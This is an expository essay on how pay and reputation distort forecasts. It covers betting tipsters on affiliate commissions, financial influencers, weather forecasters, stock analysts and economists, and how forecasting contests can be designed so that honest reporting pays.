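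In 2017 The Guardian, citing current and former tipsters, reported that some tipsters were acting on these incentives by deliberately recommending long shots while on commissions of up to 30% of bettors' losses. The Irish Times found a firm with almost 600,000 Twitter followers promoting an accumulator at 103/1, on a page with 17 advertisements for bookmakers' new-customer offers. An employee of a large tipping company told The Irish Times that the company made between €70,000 and €90,000 a month from customers' losses.

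One tipster objected that picking losers on purpose is as hard as picking winners. That is largely right for single bets, since somebody with no information loses about 5p per pound whichever side they choose. But a tipster who knows nothing about the teams can still raise the expected loss by adding legs to an accumulator. It is hard to infer a motive from accumulators, though. The employee also said that they were the most popular bets, because they promise the biggest winnings, so a tipster who cared only about followers would publish them too.

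The betting analyst Joseph Buchdahl, himself an affiliate, offered the paper a different defence. He argued that if a customer is going to lose €100, it makes no difference to them whether the bookmaker keeps all of it or passes €30 to an affiliate. This is true only if the affiliate's tips don't change how the customer bets. A customer who moves £100 of stakes from single bets to five-leg accumulators raises their average loss from £5 to about £23. Buchdahl accepted that encouraging people to lose more would be a moral problem, and he wanted the law to make affiliates disclose how they earn their money.

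### What has changed since the investigations

Sky Betting & Gaming closed its affiliate programme within days of the Guardian's report, according to Decision Marketing's *Sky Betting & Gaming axes affiliate marketing scheme*. Racing Post's *Sky Bet end affiliate programme as regulatory pressure mounts* adds as background that the Information Commissioner was investigating spam texts about gambling, and that the Gambling Commission had warned bookmakers they would be held responsible for affiliates who broke the rules.

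Bookmakers still offer this commission. iGamingFirms' *Sports Betting Affiliate Programs*, a trade comparison of eight programmes published in November 2026, lists one that offers affiliates between 25% and 45% of revenue. Two of the programmes carry negative balances forward, and the operators of two others say theirs don't. Some also offer a fixed payment per new customer, which removes the tipster's direct interest in customers' losses but rewards sign-ups regardless of what attracts them.

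British regulators mostly police what affiliates publish. In October 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld a complaint over a search advertisement by Optival, an affiliate. The concern was that it targeted people who were trying to bar themselves from gambling (Evans, 2026, *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*). A parliamentary committee recommended in 2020 that affiliates should need a licence before they could sign contracts with bookmakers. In June 2026 Responsible Affiliates in Gambling, a trade body, was still asking for licensing. Its members have a commercial interest in licensing, since they bear compliance costs that less scrupulous rivals avoid. The ASA preferred better coordination with the Gambling Commission to a single regulator.

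A licence would make it easier to exclude dishonest tipsters, but a licensed tipster on a 30% share would still earn 6.8p from the accumulator and 1.5p from the single. Tighter rules in Britain may also push some affiliates abroad. iGB Affiliate's *Under pressure* notes that offshore bookmakers often pay a larger share because they avoid British taxes and compliance costs.

### Why sell a winning tip at all?

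The tennis tip above is worth 5p for every pound staked on the favourite, so a tipster who really has such tips could bet on them instead of selling them. One reason to sell is that bookmakers can refuse the bets. Rhodes (2025), writing as chief executive of the Gambling Commission in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, confirms that bookmakers may restrict customers' accounts to manage their liabilities. In *Talking Horses*, the racing columnist Wood (2023) says bookmakers routinely close or restrict winning accounts.

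Suppose a tipster knows that a favourite has a 70% chance of winning, and a bookmaker returns £1.50 per pound on a winning bet. Each pound staked gains 5p on average, so if the bookmaker limits the tipster to £10, the tip is worth only 50p to him. Two hundred customers who can each stake £10 would gain £100 in total, and might pay the tipster £60 of it. But their bets also move the odds. Once the bookmaker has cut the return to £1.40, each pound staked brings back only 98p on average and the tip is worthless. A seller of good tips, unlike a seller of worthless ones, therefore has a reason to limit the number of customers.

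In *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988), the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed that someone with valuable information about the stock market may prefer to sell it, because trading on it alone is risky and many buyers can bear more risk than one person can. Their earlier *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986) shows that when buyers trade on the information, the price moves and reveals part of it to people who never paid. The seller may therefore earn the most by making the information less precise, for instance by adding a different random error to each buyer's copy.

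A forecaster who believes 70% might tell one customer 64% and another 77%. The customers in this model know that the forecaster has added noise to the numbers, so nobody is deceived. The forecaster still earns more this way than by selling the exact belief, even though the customers want accurate information.

So a tip for sale can have value, but tests of actual tips have had mixed results. Kendall, an academic who blogs about forecasting papers, summarises a 2000 paper by Leighton Vaughan Williams, who followed five British racing services in 1995, four on subscription and one on a premium-rate phone line. All five made a profit before tax, but none of the profits was statistically significant. These were among the best-rated services available, so the average service probably did worse. The subscriptions cost at least £99 a month. A customer who stakes £10 a time with a 5% advantage would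 need 198 bets a month to recover the £99.

*The wisdom of amateur crowds* (Brown and Reade, 2019) tested unpaid tipsters on Oddsportal, a website that ranks them by the returns on their tips but offers no prizes. Backing an outcome whenever a majority of them predicted it returned about 1.3% over some 68,000 events. Selecting the tipsters with the best past records did not improve on this, so the information seems to have been in the crowd's combined opinion.

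### Followers and skill on StockTwits

StockTwits is a social network where people post short messages about shares and can follow each other without paying. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) compares the quality of advice there with the size of its audience, using 72 million messages from 29,475 accounts between July 2013 and January 2017. The paper uses "finfluencer", short for financial influencer, for every account that posts, although half of those with a known follower count had ten followers or fewer.

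To measure skill, the researchers used software from the data company Bloomberg to label each message positive, neutral or negative about a share. They then calculated the share's abnormal return, which is its return over the next 20 trading days minus the return predicted from five market-wide factors. If the abnormal return is 3%, an account that praised the share scores +3 and an account that criticised it scores −3. An account's raw skill is its average score over all its calls.

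Raw skill averaged −0.67% a month, but the typical standard error for one account was more than 4 percentage points, so raw skill is mostly noise. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which each account's true skill is positive, zero or negative, and luck adds a random error. They chose the mix of accounts that best reproduced the spread of raw results. In that mix, 28% of accounts were skilled, and following them earned abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month. Another 17% were unskilled, with a true skill of exactly zero. The remaining 55% were "antiskilled", and following them lost 2.3% a month.

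These shares depend heavily on how long after each message one measures the return.

| Period after the message | Skilled | Unskilled | Antiskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 18.3% | 53.6% | 28.1% |
| 5 trading days | 22.2% | 31.5% | 46.3% |
| 20 trading days | 28.6% | 16.6% | 54.8% |

Antiskilled accounts outnumber skilled ones in every row, but they are a majority only in the last. An account that loses just a tenth of a percent a month counts as antiskilled. A version of the model with three subgroups on each side, instead of two, leaves no accounts at exactly zero. *Finfluencers under the Microscope*, the Swiss Finance Institute's July 2026 summary of the work, describes most finfluencers as "systematically wrong", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. It is also hard to tell which accounts are skilled, since fewer than 3% were unambiguously so.

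The comparison with followers holds even if some accounts are misclassified. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, after the sample of messages ended. Accounts with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. Accounts that posted 1% more messages had about 0.7% more followers. The busiest accounts were less likely to be skilled, as were those with a higher proportion of positive messages. Antiskilled accounts tended to recommend shares that had already risen, while skilled ones tended to go against recent price moves and the prevailing mood.

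The audience also seems to have acted on the worse advice. In a March 2024 version of their paper, Kakhbod and colleagues found that messages from antiskilled accounts strongly predicted whether small investors were buying or selling a share. Messages from skilled accounts predicted this weakly or not at all.

The main figures barely changed between versions, but the explanation did. In 2023 Kakhbod and colleagues gave the shares as 28%, 16% and 56%, and attributed the pattern to homophily, people's tendency to follow others like themselves. They also reported that trading against the antiskilled accounts earned 1.2% a month. In slides presented in January 2025, they put the shares at 29%, 16% and 55%. By May 2025 the abstract no longer included the shares or the 1.2% strategy, and emphasised a model in which social media favours engagement over skill. If the same messages can support either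 explanation, they don't settle why bad advice attracts a following.

The findings also don't show that pay produced the bad advice. The researchers had no data on what anyone earned, and an account with ten followers earned almost nothing from them. Their model assumes that each extra follower is worth something to the person posting. The data are just as consistent with cheerful, confident people posting a lot and readers enjoying cheerful, confident posts. In that case, the crowding-out that Lagerros described would happen without anyone deciding to mislead.

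Audiences sometimes choose well. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied a decade of trading in four Nordic countries on a platform that shows users' actual trades, and found that investors were more likely to follow people with strong past performance. Two features of the platform, described by Wong (2025) in *The rise of finfluencers and social implications*, probably helped. The platform rates influencers by their returns relative to the risk they took, and it keeps a trading history visible even after its owner leaves, so nobody can hide a bad record by leaving.

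The Nordic evidence on influence is also stronger, because the platform assigned some influencers to new users at random. Following an assigned influencer raised the overlap between the two people's holdings by 3.8 percentage points. Although a visible record made performance matter to the audience, the platform also employed the assigned influencers. Wong reports that influencers with such ties tended to trade more often and to favour the platform's own products. This earned the platform commission but did not improve followers' returns.

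### Why commercial forecasts overstate small chances of rain

The tips and share messages above rarely include a probability, so they can't show how an audience distorts the probabilities forecasters state, but rain forecasts can. In 2008, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study of 14 months of forecasts for 42 places by the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster that depends on its audience. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its low forecasts were poorly calibrated. When it gave a 20% chance of rain, rain fell only about 5% of the time.

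Nate Silver gives the usual explanation in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). People who leave their umbrella at home and get soaked blame the forecaster, while people who carry one on a dry day hardly notice. A service that wants to keep its viewers will therefore overstate the chance of rain. Silver contrasts this with the government's National Weather Service, whose forecasts were close to calibrated.

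We can work out how large the difference in annoyance would have to be. The calculation is the same as for the forecaster who sold ice cream and gave wet days double weight. If viewers' annoyance gives wet days w times the weight of dry ones, a forecaster who believes the chance is p does best to report

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

A w of about 4.75 would turn a belief of 5% into a report of 20%. It seems believable that viewers mind surprise rain nearly five times as much as surprise sun. But the same weight would turn a belief of 70% into a report of 92%, and the Weather Channel's forecasts in that range were roughly right. A better guess is that the asymmetry matters mainly at the low end, where people who see a forecast of 5% leave their umbrellas at home, and a forecast of 20% protects the forecaster from some of the blame if it rains.

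A viewer who knew that forecasters habitually said 20% when the chance of rain was 5% could correct for it, but one who didn't might cancel a picnic on a day that was 95% likely to stay dry.

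## What are stock analysts and economists paid for, and how does it bend their forecasts?

Tipsters mostly sell to people who don't keep records, but stock analysts at investment banks write for fund managers, who have the data and staff to check every number. Analysts usually forecast a company's earnings per share as a single figure with no probability attached, so the question about the 70% forecaster becomes whether an analyst who expects earnings of $1.10 a share does best by publishing $1.10.

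### Who pays for bank research

Fund managers traditionally get a bank's research without a separate bill, and in return they send the bank share trades, on which it earns commission. The managers vote on which analysts have helped them most, and use the votes to divide their trades among the banks. Analysts can also bring in underwriting fees by spotting companies that are likely to issue shares and helping to sell those shares to investors.

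During the internet bubble of the late 1990s, many people suspected analysts of praising companies to win this underwriting business. Two American reforms followed: a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and a 2003 settlement between regulators and large banks. Under the new restrictions, bankers could no longer help set analysts' pay, and a bank could no longer tie its research budget to its underwriting revenue, according to a Cato Institute research brief by Guan, Li, Lu and Wong. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, kept a ban on paying analysts for particular banking deals when it rewrote its own rule in 2015.

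From January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules made fund managers pay for research separately from trading commissions, a change known as unbundling. Britain allowed combined payments again in August 2024, and the EU agreed to do the same from June 2026.

None of these rules ties anyone's pay to accuracy. The American reforms removed one reason to flatter companies, and unbundling made the price of research visible, but clients still choose the research they find useful.

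Investors may also have lost some good analysts because of the American reforms. Guan and colleagues found that the share of star analysts leaving investment-bank research rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards. Share prices responded more strongly to the departing analysts' forecasts than to those of their replacements.

### One bank's pay records

*What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses a leading Wall Street bank's records of what it paid each analyst from 1988 to 2005. Median pay, in 2005 dollars, rose from about $398,000 in 1994 to $1.15 million in 2001, then fell to $648,000 in 2005. Almost all of the change was in bonuses. Guan and colleagues attribute the fall to the reforms, but pay at this bank had risen and fallen with market activity since 1988, so some of the fall would probably have happened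 without them.

The main analysis covers 401 annual pay awards from 1994 onwards. The table shows the difference in pay associated with each factor, holding the others constant. The last column compares each analyst's pay across years, which removes any fixed differences in talent between analysts.

| Factor | All analysts and years | Same analyst over time |
|---|---|---|
| "All-Star" in a magazine's poll of fund managers | +61% | +16% |
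| Star stock-picker in the Wall Street Journal | +23% | +11% |
| Each $1 million of underwriting fees from companies covered | +7% | +6% |
| Companies covered are worth 10% more in total | +1.7% | +0.7% |
| More accurate earnings forecasts | no detectable link | no detectable link |

The All-Star premium seems to reflect clients' votes more than fame. Once Groysberg and colleagues controlled for the number of votes an analyst received in the poll, appearing in the magazine made no difference to pay. The Wall Street Journal premium looks more like a payment for fame. Analysts whose recommendations returned 30% earned about 2% more a year later, while those who made the newspaper's list, which ranks analysts on those same returns, earned 16% more.

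Groysberg and colleagues found no link between analysts' pay and their accuracy, even when they tried several other measures of forecast error and used the full 18 years of data. The bank's evaluation booklet for 2005 didn't include accuracy. The bank's research director said of accuracy, "I have never tracked it", and considered an analyst good if clients paid attention to the work and paid for it. Data from a second leading bank gave similar results, although smaller firms with less underwriting business may pay differently.

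Accuracy did matter for whether analysts kept their jobs. Those who moved to a lower-status firm, or disappeared from the main database of forecasts, had made larger errors than other analysts covering the same companies. Groysberg and colleagues conclude that pay doesn't depend on accuracy over the normal range of errors, but that very bad forecasts raise the risk of dismissal.

Such a threat can distort forecasts if the bank judges an analyst's errors against those of other analysts. Suppose the average published earnings forecast, called the consensus, is $1.00, and a bank dismisses anyone whose error exceeds the consensus error by more than 10 cents. An analyst who expects $1.20 and publishes that number will lose the job if earnings come in below $1.05. Publishing $1.10 instead removes the risk, because a forecast 10 cents from the consensus can never have an error more than 10 cents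 larger.

### The rewards for optimism

Analysts also depend on the companies they cover. Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp surveyed 365 analysts for a 2015 paper and found that private conversations with a company's managers were more useful for forecasting its earnings than the analysts' own research. An analyst who annoys the managers may lose those conversations.

Hong and Kubik found in 2003 that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a 2011 review of the field by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, lists the usual explanations: optimism helps win underwriting business, encourages clients to trade, and keeps company managers friendly.

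A penalty for error limits this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose an analyst loses points equal to the square of the error in cents, but gains 6 points for every cent added to the forecast. An analyst who expects $1.00 does best by publishing $1.03, which loses 9 more points on average but gains 18. If every analyst added the same 3 cents, clients could subtract them, just as they could correct Clara's exaggerated chances of rain.

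But the analysts surveyed in 2015 also said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often raised their credibility with investors. That would give analysts a reason to depart from the consensus, at least when they are more pessimistic.

### Why a forecaster may copy

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may imitate one another and ignore their own information. The argument applies equally to analysts.

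Suppose two analysts predict, one after the other, whether a company's profits will rise or fall, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Half of all analysts are good and half are poor, and none of them knows which they are. Good analysts all see the same evidence, which points the right way 95% of the time. Poor analysts see evidence no better than a coin toss. Each analyst wants clients to think he or she is good.

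The first analyst says profits will rise, but the second analyst's evidence points to a fall. Since the two pieces of evidence are equally trustworthy, the second analyst now thinks the chances are even. If clients take both calls at face value, they will put the chance that the second analyst is good at one of these figures once the outcome is known:

| Second analyst's call | Turns out right | Turns out wrong | Average |
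|---|---|---|---|
| "Rise", like the first | 66% | 21% | 44% |
| "Fall", against the first | 63% | 3% | 33% |

Copying is better mainly because it protects the second analyst after a mistake. Good analysts share the same evidence, so two of them can be wrong together but can never disagree. An analyst who was wrong alone therefore looks almost certain to be a bad one. So the second analyst also says "rise", and clients who understand the incentive learn nothing from the second forecast.

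Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment published in 2000 that copying usually doesn't require good analysts to share evidence in this way, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. Suppose each analyst's evidence is independent, and everyone starts out thinking profits have a 70% chance of rising. If the first analyst reports favourable evidence and the second has unfavourable evidence, the two cancel, and the second analyst still thinks the chance is 70%.

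If the second analyst's evidence had been favourable, the honest forecast would have been 94%. Clients who assume honesty can therefore tell from a forecast of 70% that the evidence was unfavourable, and that evidence will probably turn out to have been wrong. With the same mix of good and poor analysts as before, the second analyst can expect clients to put the chance that he or she is good at 26% after saying 70% and at 49% after saying 94%, so would do best by saying 94% despite believing 70%.

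### Why a forecaster may shade, blur or exaggerate

A forecaster working alone can face a similar problem. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen consider someone who forecasts a number, such as economic growth, and wants to seem well informed. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, but the forecaster's private evidence points to 6%. If that evidence is as reliable as the common expectation, the honest forecast is 4%, halfway between them.

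If clients hear a forecast of 4% and assume it is honest, they can work out that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 6%. The forecaster expects growth of 4%, so that evidence will probably look 2 points too high. If the forecaster reports 3% instead, clients will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. The best report is therefore 3%, which is closer to what everybody already thought.

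This trick stops working once clients expect it, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasts can then no longer fully reveal the forecaster's evidence. The forecaster may still be able to show whether the evidence was above or below the common expectation. If growth typically differs from 2% by about 2 points, the forecaster would choose between 3.1% and 0.9%. These forecasts are unbiased, but they leave out most of the detail in the evidence.

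This distortion would not occur if clients committed in advance to judging the forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome. In this model, the best report would then be 4%. The distortion arises because clients instead try to work out what the forecaster knew and how good that evidence was.

Forecasters who know how good they are can also have a reason to exaggerate how much they differ from the common expectation. If that expectation is 3% growth, a good forecaster with evidence of 6% might trust it enough to forecast 5%, while a weak one with the same evidence should say 3%. Good forecasters therefore differ more from the common expectation on average, and a weak forecaster can imitate them by saying 5%. This is risky because growth will probably be close to 3%, and clients will see the result. Marinovic and colleagues say that forecasters tend to exaggerate when the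 common expectation is already precise, and to shade their forecasts toward it when the outcome is very uncertain. When the outcome is very uncertain, even a forecaster with little skill may have reason to say something unusual, so distance from the common expectation is a poor sign of talent.

### Do analysts copy in practice?

Honest analysts' forecasts can bunch together because analysts share most of their information, so bunching doesn't prove copying. A better test is whether forecast errors are predictable, since honest analysts' errors shouldn't be. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst publishes $1.10. If such forecasts are honest, earnings should exceed $1.10 about half the time. This should happen more often if analysts shade their forecasts towards the consensus, and less often if they exaggerate their differences from it.

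Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati ran a test of this kind on earnings forecasts in 2006 and found that analysts exaggerated, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information.

The evidence on careers seems to point the other way. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that analysts who made bold forecasts, far from the consensus, were more likely to lose their jobs, and that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones. Marcelino's 2015 master's dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, applied a similar method to American analysts from 1983 to 2013. It also found that bolder analysts were more likely to lose their jobs, even after allowing for accuracy, but that boldness and inaccuracy both had less effect on job loss from 2003 onwards.

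Marcelino links the change to the reforms, but the dissertation counts any analyst who stops submitting forecasts to the database as having lost a job, even those who left by choice. Guan and colleagues found that 31% of departing star analysts went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital firms after the reforms, up from 24% before. If more departures were voluntary, the link between bad forecasts and leaving would weaken even if banks were just as strict as before.

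The two sets of findings could both be true. The threat of dismissal may restrain young analysts while established ones exaggerate, and the average forecast could still overshoot. Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those close to the consensus, which suggests that many analysts were bold because they had better information, not for strategic reasons.

But some studies of the forecasts themselves find copying. Huang, Krishnan, Shon and Zhou, in *Who Herds? Who Doesn't?*, estimate that more than 60% of analysts move towards the consensus. *Do financial analysts herd* tests whether forecasts bunch together or spread out as the number of forecasters grows, and finds strong evidence of an incentive to copy. These methods differ in how they estimate what an honest analyst would have said, which nobody observes, so I don't think counting studies can settle the disagreement.

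### Economists and the value of a headline

Magazines and newsletters survey dozens of economists for forecasts of growth or inflation, then write up whoever came closest and rarely mention who came last. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) analyzes what happens when an economist's pay depends partly on this publicity.

Suppose 20 economists all agree that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%, and that those who are right share the publicity equally. If all 20 say 2%, each has a 50% chance of a twentieth of the publicity, while anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of all of it. Economists keep switching until five say 1%, ten say 2% and five say 3%, at which point each expects the same share. They publish three different forecasts despite having identical beliefs.

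Pay for accuracy pulls the forecasts back towards 2%. The model therefore predicts that the economists who gain most from publicity will make the most unusual forecasts. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American growth published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have only themselves to advertise, tended to be furthest from the consensus. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, whose employers use the forecasts for planning, tended to be closest.

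Most of these forecasters would have been more accurate if they had stayed near the consensus. Among 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period, and the consensus's typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. The forecasters may have strayed from it to get publicity, or because they were overconfident. People who trust their own unusual views may also be more likely to start their own firms, which would produce the same difference between industries even if nobody was seeking publicity.

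Lamont found in 2002 that older and more established economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This fits the idea that forecasters become bolder once they know their own ability or have less to lose. Better information is a less likely explanation, since it should have made their forecasts more accurate.

Anonymous surveys should help to separate publicity-seeking from sincere disagreement, because nobody can become famous through them. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in an anonymous American survey were more spread out than those in a *Business Week* survey that named its forecasters. This may be only weak evidence against the publicity explanation, because people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication.

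### When copying pays and when boldness pays

Forecasters are most tempted to copy others when they are unsure of their own ability and could lose their job over one conspicuous mistake. A recent move to a new employer seems to have a similar effect. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that analysts stay much closer to the consensus after such a move, with no significant effect on their accuracy. Forecasters are more tempted to be bold if they have an established name, or if they would gain a lot from being right alone and lose little from being wrong. Contests with explicit prizes strengthen this last incentive.

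The effect of uncertainty is less clear. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which analysts copied more when the environment was uncertain or the outcome was further away. But in a laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023), people paid for seeming well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand. The results may reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which usually occur together in an uncertain market. Forecasters have less to shade towards when the common expectation is vague, but less reason to depart from that expectation when their private evidence is vague.

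Most professionals face both pressures at once. Marinovic and colleagues combine them in one model, in which forecasters exaggerate if competition to be the most accurate matters enough and shade their forecasts if reputation does. Honest forecasting is best only at the exact balance where the two pressures cancel. If concern for reputation is strong enough, forecasts become vague.

They then estimated the balance from 1,318 *Business Week* forecasts of American growth for 1972 to 2004. The economists gave their private evidence a weight of about 0.27, when the honest weight was about 0.13. If everyone expected growth of 3% and an economist's own evidence pointed to 5%, the honest forecast would be about 3.3% and the published one about 3.5%. The estimate is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts cover only 33 years and economists tend to be surprised by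 the same events. Overconfidence could produce the same pattern. In either case, a reader would correct the forecasts by halving each economist's distance from the common expectation.

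## What changes when forecasters are paid for beating one another?

Forecasting contests usually award a prize to whoever has the best total score. Economists who hope for a headline also compete, but for an informal prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that outside laboratories, organisers rarely pay people their proper scores, and most forecasting for rewards is a competition for rank. A single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

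An organiser can reward forecasters for beating one another by subtracting their rivals' scores from their own, or by paying them by rank. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly when rivals' scores are subtracted, but not when they are paid by rank.

### Subtracting a rival's score

Suppose the market organiser hires two forecasters, Dana and Emil, and pays each of them their own score minus the other's. Dana believes the chance of rain is 60%, and Emil will say 70%. His Brier loss will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Dana's forecast can't change those numbers, so she maximises her expected pay by maximising her own expected score, which means saying 60% whatever Emil says.

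With more than two forecasters, the organiser can subtract the average score of the others from each one's score, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. Metaculus, a large forecasting website, does this with log scores. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a forecaster's "peer score" on a question as 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of everyone else.

Witkowski and colleagues warn that dividing by the rivals' scores doesn't work, because it gives one outcome more weight than the other, as a skill score does. If the organiser splits a fixed pot between Dana and Emil in proportion to 1 minus each one's Brier loss, Dana does best by reporting about 56%.

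### Paying only the winner

Now suppose the organiser gives a bonus to whichever forecaster has the lower Brier loss. If Dana says 60%, she beats Emil only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she says 75%, she beats him if it rains, which she thinks has a 60% chance. Saying 75% raises her expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.2625, but the bonus doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

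If Emil expects this, he has a reason to report more than 75% himself. The two can push each other up to 100%, where they tie and neither gains by reporting less. The organiser then learns only that both think rain is more likely than not.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest between two forecasters who each care partly about their own score and partly about being the best. They found that such forecasters typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose Dana believes an event has a 60% chance, and the organiser pays her $100 × (1 − Brier loss) plus a bonus for beating Emil. Reporting 71% instead of 60% costs her $1.21 on average but raises her chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the exaggeration is worthwhile for any bonus above about $6.

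In a contest with three forecasters, the best one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50% and the contestants forecast 50%, 90% and 10%. One of the two extreme forecasts will be closest to the outcome whether or not the event happens, so the contestant who knows the true chance can win outright only by forecasting below 10% or above 90%.

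Some contestants do plan this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, hosted by Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes.

### How often does the best forecaster win?

Even if all forecasters are honest, a mediocre one may win the prize. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 300 contestants and 100 questions about events whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were all off by the same amount, up or down at random, and this amount ranged from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

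In one-on-one comparisons, the better forecaster usually won. A forecaster who was 10 points off beat one who was 20 points off in 92% of comparisons. But in the contest as a whole, first place went most often to people who ranked only about 100th out of 300 for accuracy, and those at the very top of that ranking never won.

This happens because the best contestants make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while the scores of the many slightly worse contestants vary more. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and has a total Brier loss of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random loses 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of losing less than 25. If 20 such people enter, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster.

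When Aldous made every contestant in his simulation less accurate, the better ones became more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. The simulation assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real contestants read the same news and tend to make similar errors, which leaves fewer lucky outliers.

There is also evidence that real contests detect skill. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agency IARPA, called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that these forecasters remained accurate over hundreds of further questions.

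Adding questions makes the best forecaster more likely to win, but slowly. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) estimates that on evenly balanced events, a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a contest run by the University of York's mathematics department on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. The winning margin was 0.002 in average Brier score. MacKay estimates that it would have taken a margin of about 0.02 to show skill, so the win was probably luck.

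### Why a leader plays safe

With a few World Cup matches left, MacKay was ahead of the head of department, who had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones that almost matched the odds. When two contestants make the same forecasts, their scores move together and the lead can't change. Contestants who are behind have an incentive to gamble. After the department switched to the log score, some contestants put 100% on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

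MacKay's remedy is to collect every forecast before the first match, which hides the leaderboard. But a forecaster who knows she is much better than the others is effectively ahead before the contest begins. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that she will then move her forecasts towards theirs.

Suppose a contest has 25 questions, and on each one outcome has an 80% chance. An expert knows which outcome that is. Her rivals have no idea, so they forecast 50% on every question.

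| Expert says | Expected Brier loss per question | Wins if the likelier outcome fails at most | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1600 | 8 times | 95.3% |
| 65% | 0.1825 | 10 times | 99.4% |

The expert accepts a smaller expected lead in exchange for a steadier score. Monroe and colleagues prove that such distortions persist in contests like this one however many questions there are, though contest organisers have often assumed that enough questions would remove them. With more questions, the expert is almost sure to win either way and gains less by shading her forecasts, but honesty never becomes the better choice.

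Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants are nearly honest when they are evenly matched and unsure what the other will say. Each question then has only a small effect on who wins. Over that small range, the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score, so maximising the score nearly maximises the chance of winning. They don't expect this to hold in a larger group of good forecasters, because each then has to beat the best of the others, which again rewards exaggeration.

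### Letting chance pick the winner

No contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is a lottery. For one event and n contestants, each contestant wins the prize with

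chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. The chances always add up to 1. This is the subtraction method again, but it pays in lottery tickets, so it needs only one prize and risk aversion doesn't matter. The table compares Dana's prospects under three schemes, given her belief of 60% and Emil's report of 70%.

| Scheme | Dana says 60% | Dana says 75% |
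|---|---|---|
| Own score minus Emil's, on average | +0.0100 | −0.0125 |
| Chance of the prize if the better score wins | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of the prize in the lottery | 50.5% | 49.4% |

The drawback is that the lottery barely favours good forecasters. With 100 contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2%, even if the other 99 are completely certain and wrong. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins the prize. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy as long as contestants believe the questions are independent.

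Frongillo and colleagues worked out how many questions are enough. With n contestants, the number grows in proportion to n log n for the repeated lottery, but only log n for an ordinary contest with honest contestants. Going from 100 contestants to 1,000 therefore takes about 15 times as many questions in the lottery and 1.5 times as many in the ordinary contest.

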